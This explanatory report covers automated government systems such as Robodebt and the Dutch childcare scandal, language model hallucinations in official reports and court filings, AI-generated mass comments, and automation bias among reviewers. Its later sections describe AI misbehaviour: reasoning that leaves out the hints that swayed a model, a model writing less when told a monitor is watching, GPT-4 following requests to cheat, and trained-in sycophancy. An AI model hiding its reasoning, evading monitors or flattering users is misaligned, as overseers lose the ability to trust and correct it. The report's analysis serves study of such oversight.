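The Dutch case is the only one of the three known to have involved a model that learned from data. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model, trained on earlier cases, to choose which applications officials should check by hand. The model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and the national data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

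The score led to a check, but the heaviest losses came from what officials did afterwards. They applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the entire year's allowance. A missing receipt or an unpaid contribution could leave a family on a modest income owing tens of thousands of euros. As in Australia, the burden of proof fell on the people least able to meet it.

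In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, and a legal adviser inside the tax authority warned her superiors. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government set up a compensation scheme for tens of thousands of parents.

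The number of victims does not measure the model's error rate, because many of the families came under suspicion when investigators looked into the whole childcare agency they used. The model made the system more discriminatory, but even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents into a process that could ruin them over a small gap in their paperwork.

### What happened to trust

People probably trust the government less after receiving a false debt. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission into Robodebt, states that the scheme undermined many people's willingness to trust government services and engage with them, but it does not measure the size of this effect. In Michigan, the agency's director spoke in 2017 of restoring public trust in the system, also without giving a figure for how much trust had been lost. The Dutch cabinet's resignation is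 evidence of a political crisis, but it provides little evidence of what the affected parents came to believe.

To measure the effect on trust, researchers would need to compare people who received false debts with similar people who did not, preferably using surveys from before and after. National trust surveys are a poor substitute because a few hundred thousand victims are a small part of the population and many other events affect the answers.

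Participation is also hard to interpret. About 116,000 people registered for the 2026 Robodebt settlement, far fewer than the 433,000 the scheme had billed. Some of the others may have wanted nothing more to do with the government, but they may equally have missed the notice or decided that a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 was not worth the trouble. One objector to the settlement argued that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the 2021 settlement had not required it.

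The institutions had become less trustworthy, whether or not public trust in them fell. A recipient who believed a Robodebt letter might pay money they did not owe.

### Were these failures of AI at all?

Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. The software did what its designers wanted, and ministers and senior officials kept it running after they had good reason to stop. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* recounts that the people the commission referred for possible investigation were politicians and public servants. Readers could fairly object that the scheme was a bad human policy and that calling it misaligned AI lets those people off too lightly.

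The early history of the scheme supports this objection, because the averaging rule caused harm with or without much automation. In the 2015 pilots, staff carried out the process manually and still relied on the tax figures when a recipient did not respond. Later, when the online system failed, the department hired large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and the false debts continued.

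But automation also made the plan look worthwhile. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officers who examined each file would have found many of the errors, but examining hundreds of thousands of files would have cost more than the government was willing to pay. Software let the government accuse people at little expense and leave them to check whether the accusations were correct.

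The scheme also fits part of the definition of misalignment, because it served managers who wanted savings but conflicted with the law the department existed to carry out. When those in charge kept the scheme after being told about its errors, it came close to deliberate corruption in Lessig's sense.

Robodebt and MiDAS show that an automated system can turn an agency against the people it serves even without intelligence or a hidden goal. A simple system can also be opaque. Robodebt recipients could not understand their debts because the department did not explain them, and an honest paragraph in the letter would have been enough. The department had control of the system and could have switched off income averaging on any day of the scheme, but it lacked managers willing to act on what they knew.

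These cases are much weaker evidence about systems that learn. Darius and colleagues note that people can generally explain the conclusions of software built on explicit rules, whereas a machine-learning system stores what it has learned across many numbers that have no clear meaning individually. A system that continues to train may also give a different answer to the same case later. Robodebt cannot show whether such a system would develop goals of its own, conceal its faults or resist correction. Nor can it show that a learned system would make more mistakes, since a good model with access to payslips would probably have been much more accurate than income averaging.

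All three cases are notorious failures. Software that pays people correctly doesn't prompt a royal commission, so these cases also give no estimate of how often automated decisions go wrong.

Errors like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme could be harder to expose if a learned system made them. Once lawyers, tribunal members and journalists knew that the department was averaging income, they could explain exactly why the debts were wrong, and a court could declare that averaged income did not prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Publishing a single line of Robodebt's rules would have revealed the fault. With a learned model, experts might have the whole program and still need thousands of past cases, with reliable records of what each person was really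 owed, to find out whom it was treating wrongly.

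## How are language models affecting official work now?

Language models fail less predictably than a fixed rule like Robodebt's income averaging. Officials now use them to write reports, gather intelligence, review contracts and draft court orders. A model may invent a study, a court case or a football match and include it among accurate sentences, which researchers call hallucinating.

### Why language models invent facts

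Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to be useful and accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how both stages lead to invented facts.

A language model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If that birthday is missing from the training text, the model can still produce a plausible date because it has learned what birthdays look like. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

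According to one mathematical analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of the share that never appear at all.

A more general result is that a pretrained model makes errors in its own writing at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements from a list that is half true statements and half plausible falsehoods. If it misclassifies 5% of the list, its error rate in writing will be at least about 10%. This holds even if every sentence in its training text is true, but it assumes that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match that text.

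A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and the second stage of training could teach it to do so. But developers compare models on tests that usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, guessing earns a higher score on average than answering "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, but gives 36 false answers. The second model ranks higher, although an official would be safer using the first.

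Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. In general, for a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, so the average score from answering would be

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and the guessing model's score falls from 64 to 28. At 90% the penalty is nine points and its score falls to −260.

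Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Test accuracy is therefore another proxy that rewards the wrong behaviour, in this case guessing. Their evidence that this makes hallucinations persist is indirect, because they calculated which answers score best and did not train similar models under different scoring rules. Giving a model a search engine helps, but these tests still reward it for guessing when the search finds nothing.

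### How much newer models have improved

Newer models invent facts less often on some tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, had a much lower hallucination rate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the figures on launch day, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol. The revision lowered Astra's reported rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

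Independent tests also show progress, but the result depends on what they count. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. A model that refused to answer any questions would score 0%, so this rate has to be read alongside accuracy.

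Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 questions in 100 wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right answers and five wrong ones per 100 questions. A ranking by accuracy puts Fable first, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

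Models make more errors on harder tasks. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and asked them to support factual claims with sources. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated about 30% of the time with web search and 60% without it. Often the model cited a real source that did not contain the claimed information. The test questions were deliberately difficult, and developers have released stronger models since, so 30% is a poor estimate of the error rate in everyday use today.

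Progress has also been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommended software packages that do not exist. The best of five models from the 2025–26 generation did so in 3.63% of mentions, almost the same as the best 2024 model's 3.59%. The five did not include the most capable models of late 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and co-authors that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal tools that look up real documents before answering.

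### Inventions in official documents

None of these tests measures how often official documents contain made-up material. The public knows about such cases because somebody checked. In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The firm's report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Robodebt court judgment. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors.

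The department had commissioned the review to find out whether an automated system was treating people lawfully, and the version it received contained false legal evidence produced by a language model. Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

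The evidence of AI use is less direct in a US report on children's health. A presidential commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report in May 2025 as the basis for a national strategy. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the report's roughly 500 sources did not exist. An epidemiologist listed as the author of a paper on anxiety in teenagers said she had not written it.

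The *Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the commission replaced the references. Officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI, and they maintained that the report's substance was sound. The commission published its strategy in September.

When cited sources turned out not to exist, Deloitte's client and the White House made essentially the same defence, that the conclusions had not changed. Either other evidence supported those conclusions or the sources were never the reason for them. Readers cannot easily tell which, though public documents include citations so that readers can check the basis for their conclusions.

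In October 2025, a local safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, relying on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The intelligence mentioned a previous match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

When Members of Parliament pressed the force to explain the error, its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them in January 2026 that the force did not use AI. He later wrote to correct this, because the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The police inspectorate found other faults, including exaggerated claims about the behaviour of Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that month. The ban might well have gone ahead without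 the invented match, but a police force that wants a particular answer has little reason to question evidence that supports it.

In early 2025 an engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used OpenAI models to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel because it could do without the work or do it itself. The engineer's tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". It also wrongly valued more than a thousand contracts at US$34 million each, when some were worth as little as US$35,000.

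Journalists at ProPublica obtained the code and published their analysis in June 2025. They found that the department had already cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The engineer acknowledged the tool's mistakes and said nobody should follow its output unchecked. The department said that its staff had reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, so it is unclear how much the tool influenced each decision.

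Much of the fault here lay in the design, since no model could judge a long contract from its opening pages. The false values are still the most worrying of these errors, because an outsider can find out in minutes that a cited study doesn't exist but can't check a figure in an internal list. False references are therefore probably overrepresented in the cases that reach the public, compared with false numbers and bad summaries. In all four cases, outsiders exposed the problem after the responsible office had missed it or let it through, for reasons discussed in the next section.

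### Invented cases in court

Courts catch more of these errors because each side has a reason to check the other's sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked about them, the lawyers produced copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm US$5,000.

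The case is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

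Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors in such filings. Just over half were citations of cases that did not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A misdescribed case is harder to detect than an invented one because a clerk who looks it up will find that it exists.

Trained lawyers make these mistakes too. A British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Days later the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer to an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post by guestposter, quotes the report, in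 which two judges call the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). But the opponent and the court spend time and money looking for cases that don't exist, as a New York judge complained in the same article.

Invented material does more damage when it appears in a judge's own order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's temporary order against a Mississippi law restricting the teaching of diversity in public schools. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision, included invented passages of legislation and relied on statements from people who did not exist. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but called the errors clerical.

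On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction in the case and ordered another judge to take over. The court objected to the AI errors, which had given observers a reason to doubt the judge's impartiality, but it also accused the lower court of ignoring and manipulating the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Dechert also reports that a state judge in Oklahoma admitted using ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two cases that don't exist.

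Charlotin's count can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. A case enters the database only if somebody spots the fabrication, a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin finds the decision. He includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and he leaves out false citations that had nothing to do with AI.

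The number of recorded cases can rise even as models improve. The database recorded 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025, so the pace roughly doubled. If the number of AI-assisted filings had tripled over the same period, the rate of detected errors per filing would have fallen by about a quarter. AI use is certainly growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts are also looking harder for errors. The count still measures a burden on courts, since judges had to deal with each case regardless of the error rate.

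### When writing to the government costs nothing

Public bodies also receive text written by models. Models make letters easier to write, so an agency can receive more than its staff can read, as in the earlier example of the benefits agency. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a congestion game, in which many people draw on a shared resource, here officials' attention, and each has a reason to take more of it.

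Suppose an office can read 1,000 letters a month and 100 groups send ten each, so it reads them all. One group then uses a language model to send 100 letters. If the office picks letters at random, it will read about 92 of that group's letters and about nine from each of the others. The other groups respond by sending 100 each. The office now receives 10,000 letters and again reads about ten from each group, so no group has gained and 9,000 letters go unread.

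Many agencies cannot ignore the extra submissions, because the law requires them to accept and consider what people send. They may respond by demanding complicated forms or charging for faster handling. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that such barriers favour organisations with staff and money, so they can keep out the people with the fewest resources even after the extra submissions have stopped.

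In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. Volunteers who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then informed officials and withdrew his comments.

In 2025, southern California's regional air quality agency considered rules to phase out gas heaters, and a commercial campaign used an AI-based advocacy platform to generate more than 20,000 comments against them. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The comments may have influenced the close vote, but local governments and businesses also opposed the rules, and no one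 has isolated the comments' effect.

Campaigns of fake public comments predate language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator in 2017 about internet rules were fake. Many used near-identical wording, which made them fairly easy to group and discount. A language model can word each comment differently, so an agency can no longer rely on repetition to identify a campaign.

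The effort that appeals once took also kept out people with good cases, which weakens the congestion argument's assumption that the old level of effort was about right. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people never appealed fraud findings that the unemployment agency later reversed. A tool that wrote a competent appeal for each of them would have swamped the agency, but the agency's mistakes would have justified those appeals. An office that makes many mistakes needs more appeals, even though they would be a burden to one whose decisions are sound.

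### Using AI to sort the letters

An agency that receives too many letters to read can use AI to group those that make the same argument, pick out urgent ones and send each letter to the right official. This could help people who have a strong case but write badly, if the software looks for facts and ignores style. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which good writing swayed human reviewers even when the facts behind it were weak.

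Software that filters mail can keep staff from seeing genuine appeals. Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 letters from an automated campaign and 1,000 genuine appeals. A filter stops 95% of the campaign letters and wrongly stops 5% of the appeals. Staff then receive 1,000 campaign letters and 950 appeals, so about half of their reading is still wasted and 50 appeals go unread. A stricter filter might stop 99% of the campaign letters and 20% of the appeals. Staff would have only 200 campaign letters to read, but 200 appeals would go unread.

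Trying to detect AI writing makes this worse, because whether AI wrote a letter doesn't determine the letter's merit. A claimant with poor English may use a chatbot to describe a real disability, while a campaign can evade many detectors by lightly rewriting its text. Detectors may therefore wrongly exclude the people who most needed help with writing.

Other designs reduce the need to sort free text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest consultations in which people vote on short statements, and panels of citizens chosen at random. The consultations still need a way to stop one person from voting many times. Neither design can replace an appeal, because somebody has to read the facts of each person's case.

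A filter's errors are also hard for staff to see, because nobody in the office reads the letters it discards. Staff could estimate the damage by reading a random sample of those letters, but in the first example above, only 50 of the 19,050 discarded letters are genuine appeals, so a sample of 400 would contain about one.

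## Why do human reviewers miss the errors?

Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs reportedly reviewed the AI tool's list before cancelling any contracts. Staff at Deloitte could have looked up a citation, and staff at West Midlands Police could have looked up a football fixture. Most plans for using AI in government depend on human reviewers to catch its mistakes, but reviewers often miss them. Michigan's investigators let through thousands of false fraud findings.

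### Too much trust in the machine

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the software did not flag. A caseworker in the benefits agency might approve a refusal even though the medical letter in front of her contradicts it. She might also pay a fraudulent claim because no warning appeared on her screen.

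A reviewer can miss errors without being lazy or in awe of technology. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explain automation bias by the way people divide limited attention. If the software is right 98% of the time, a caseworker who approves everything unread will also be right 98% of the time, and she will have more time for her other work. If she reads every file, she will find, on average, at most one mistake per fifty files. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

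A language model's advice also comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible. In a small 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and co-authors, doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI worked through cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Doctors whose recommendations included planted errors diagnosed the cases less accurately than doctors who saw only correct recommendations.

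Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed a much weaker bias or none.

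*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) indicates how large the effect is among experts. Medical specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an estimate from an AI system (not a language model). In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The proportion of good to bad switches depends on how often the AI is right, so a more accurate system might have helped these specialists overall.

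People also reject good advice from software, a tendency that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) calls algorithm aversion. The type of task and the level of automation help predict whether people will trust the software too much or too little.

### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may trust a prediction more when it matches what they already believe about a group of people, which researchers call selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands, and also for automation bias, the tendency to give machines special deference. They showed members of the public a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so the study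 found no sign of automation bias.

In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they think had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody had run the same test on civil servants before the scandal, so there is no baseline.

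*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about White defendants with the same risk score. The disparity in these cases came from how the judges used the scores.

An agency can easily overlook such a pattern. Suppose its software wrongly accuses 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority, and reviewers clear 30 of the first group and 60 of the second. The agency's overall figures will show that reviewers caught 45% of the errors, but not that innocent people from the minority were half as likely to be cleared as those from the majority.

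### When review adds errors

Good software makes far more correct decisions than wrong ones, so reviewers have many more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. Suppose the benefits agency's software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of these errors, leaving 1,200. They also wrongly overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, which adds 980. The agency ends up with 2,180 errors, 180 more than it would have had without review.

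More generally, let e be the software's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e).

At a 2% error rate, c must be more than 49 times f, so reviewers who wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions would have to catch more than 49% of the errors. The table shows how reviewers with c at 40% and f at 1% would affect three different systems.

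| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 900 | 6,900 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 980 | 2,180 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 300 | 995 | 1,295 |

The reviewers remove almost a third of the errors from the worst system but more than double the errors of the best one. An agency that keeps the same review process while its software improves could reach a point where the process does harm. The agency might not notice, because a manager who counts only the errors reviewers caught will record 800 successes in the 2% case.

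These figures are invented, and they give every error the same weight. A wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrong approval costs the agency some money. If reviewers look only at refusals, every mistaken reversal will be an unjustified payment. An agency could sensibly accept more unjustified payments in return for fewer wrong refusals, even if total errors rose.

### Why the model's reasons may mislead

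A reviewer could more easily spot a bad refusal of a claim if she knew what had caused it. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an agency could keep this text in the claimant's file. But the text may leave out something that affected the answer. A model might refuse a claim because of the claimant's postcode but write that a form was missing. If the form really is missing, the reviewer will confirm this and approve the refusal.

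Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark added, such as a claim that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the remark probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic ran this kind of test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both often used hints without mentioning them.

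Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Even with R1, someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed the influence in about four cases out of ten.

The type of hint also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor who tried only harmful hints would have concluded that R1's reasoning was almost completely reliable.

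*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without artificial planted hints. One way to detect it is to ask a model to compare two things, then reverse their order in the question. If the model first says that claimant A is more severely disabled than claimant B, then says that B is more severely disabled than A, and gives a different kind of argument each time, at least one of those arguments probably did not produce its answer.

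Written reasoning may also become harder to use as models change. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Gizmodo in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less. OpenAI said its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

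Part of the concern is about Astra's design. Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of the work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning.

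Even an accurate explanation may not help a reviewer. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out yourself. For example, a caseworker can check the date a doctor gave in seconds if the model points to the right page of the file, but three paragraphs on why the claimant seems fit for work give her more to read and little she can check. If accidental omissions can mislead her, a model that deliberately steers her could do so more easily.

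### How delegation affects honesty

People who hand a task to a machine may have reasons not to look closely at how it does the job. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. An honest player would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

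In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. One group told the machine exactly what to report for each roll. Another chose a set of example reports to train it on, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. A third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let people choose whether to delegate and got very similar results:

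| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | about 75% |
| Chose its training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

People who set the dial could profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. The last figure may overstate their dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some participants may have seen a middle setting as a fair compromise. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as they could.

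When people gave instructions in ordinary language, the effect was much smaller. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. In the die game, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from other people.

However, GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests to cheat fully, while human agents complied with 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. Telling the model explicitly not to cheat at the specific task reduced compliance more than general appeals to ethics did, but usually did not eliminate it. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often.

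The experiments involved cheating for a few cents in a game, whereas officials in a public agency have legal duties and can lose their jobs. The results still suggest how an agency could cheat without anyone ordering it to. A manager can set a savings target and leave the method to the software, as Robodebt's planners left the checking to its recipients. If he gives caseworkers the same target, some may refuse to turn away valid claims, and he will then have to drop the idea or order it in writing.

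### Can human oversight make things worse?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can protect bad software from criticism. He examined 41 laws and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stressed human discretion, which helps only if people use it well. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

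Green also finds a contradiction in human oversight. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct its predictions. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that judges may not notice when it has influenced them.

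A reviewer also gives an agency's leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had given him the system.

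Green calls it an open empirical question whether better review would help, and some evidence suggests it would. Asking people to decide before they see the software's answer reduces over-reliance, though it does not remove it. The specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first, but the AI's advice still led them to abandon 38 correct answers. Making reviewers answerable for their decisions also helps, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. That paper itself studied a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child neglect, and Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many of the tool's errors.

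An agency can also choose which cases people review. In the example with 2,000 errors, suppose the agency can identify 10,000 doubtful cases that contain half of the errors. The same reviewers would correct 400 of those 1,000 errors and wrongly change 90 of the 9,000 correct decisions, so total errors would fall to 1,690. The gain depends on the agency finding the doubtful cases, and a model that is confidently wrong about a group of claimants will not mark their cases as doubtful.

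This evidence suggests that Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too general, since the same reviewers can do harm under one procedure and good under another. His argument about blame does not depend on that claim. Spending three minutes on each of 100,000 files takes 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three full-time staff. Spending half an hour on each would take about thirty staff. A director who hires three people has already limited how many errors they can catch, but a claimant who is wrongly refused will see a caseworker's name on the decision.

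## Could an AI adviser steer the people it advises?

A minister who asks a language model to set out her options on housing benefit may have nothing to check the answer against, whereas a caseworker reviewing a refusal has the claimant's file. The answer may even shape what she thinks the options are. An AI adviser could steer her by agreeing with what she already believes, by giving advice that its owner has slanted, or by pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers have measured the first two effects in experiments, and both have appeared in products that millions of people use. Nobody has publicly documented a case of an AI steering a government towards a hidden objective.

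### Why models learn to flatter

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. People pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Mrinank Sharma and co-authors examined a set of these comparisons in 2023 and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to a correct one.

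Training can magnify a slight preference. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. A standard reward model will give that answer a slightly higher score. The usual training method pushes the language model towards high scores but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and the training works perfectly,

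odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (0.55/0.45)^(1/β).

If the original model agreed with users half the time and β is 1, the trained model agrees 55% of the time, which is how often the raters preferred agreement. If β is 0.1, it agrees 88% of the time, even though the raters' preference was only mild.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, praise bad ideas and encourage users' anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

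The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied on the test and trial results. The flattery was so crude that users widely posted examples of it, which allowed OpenAI to correct the fault quickly, but a milder version might have stayed in place.

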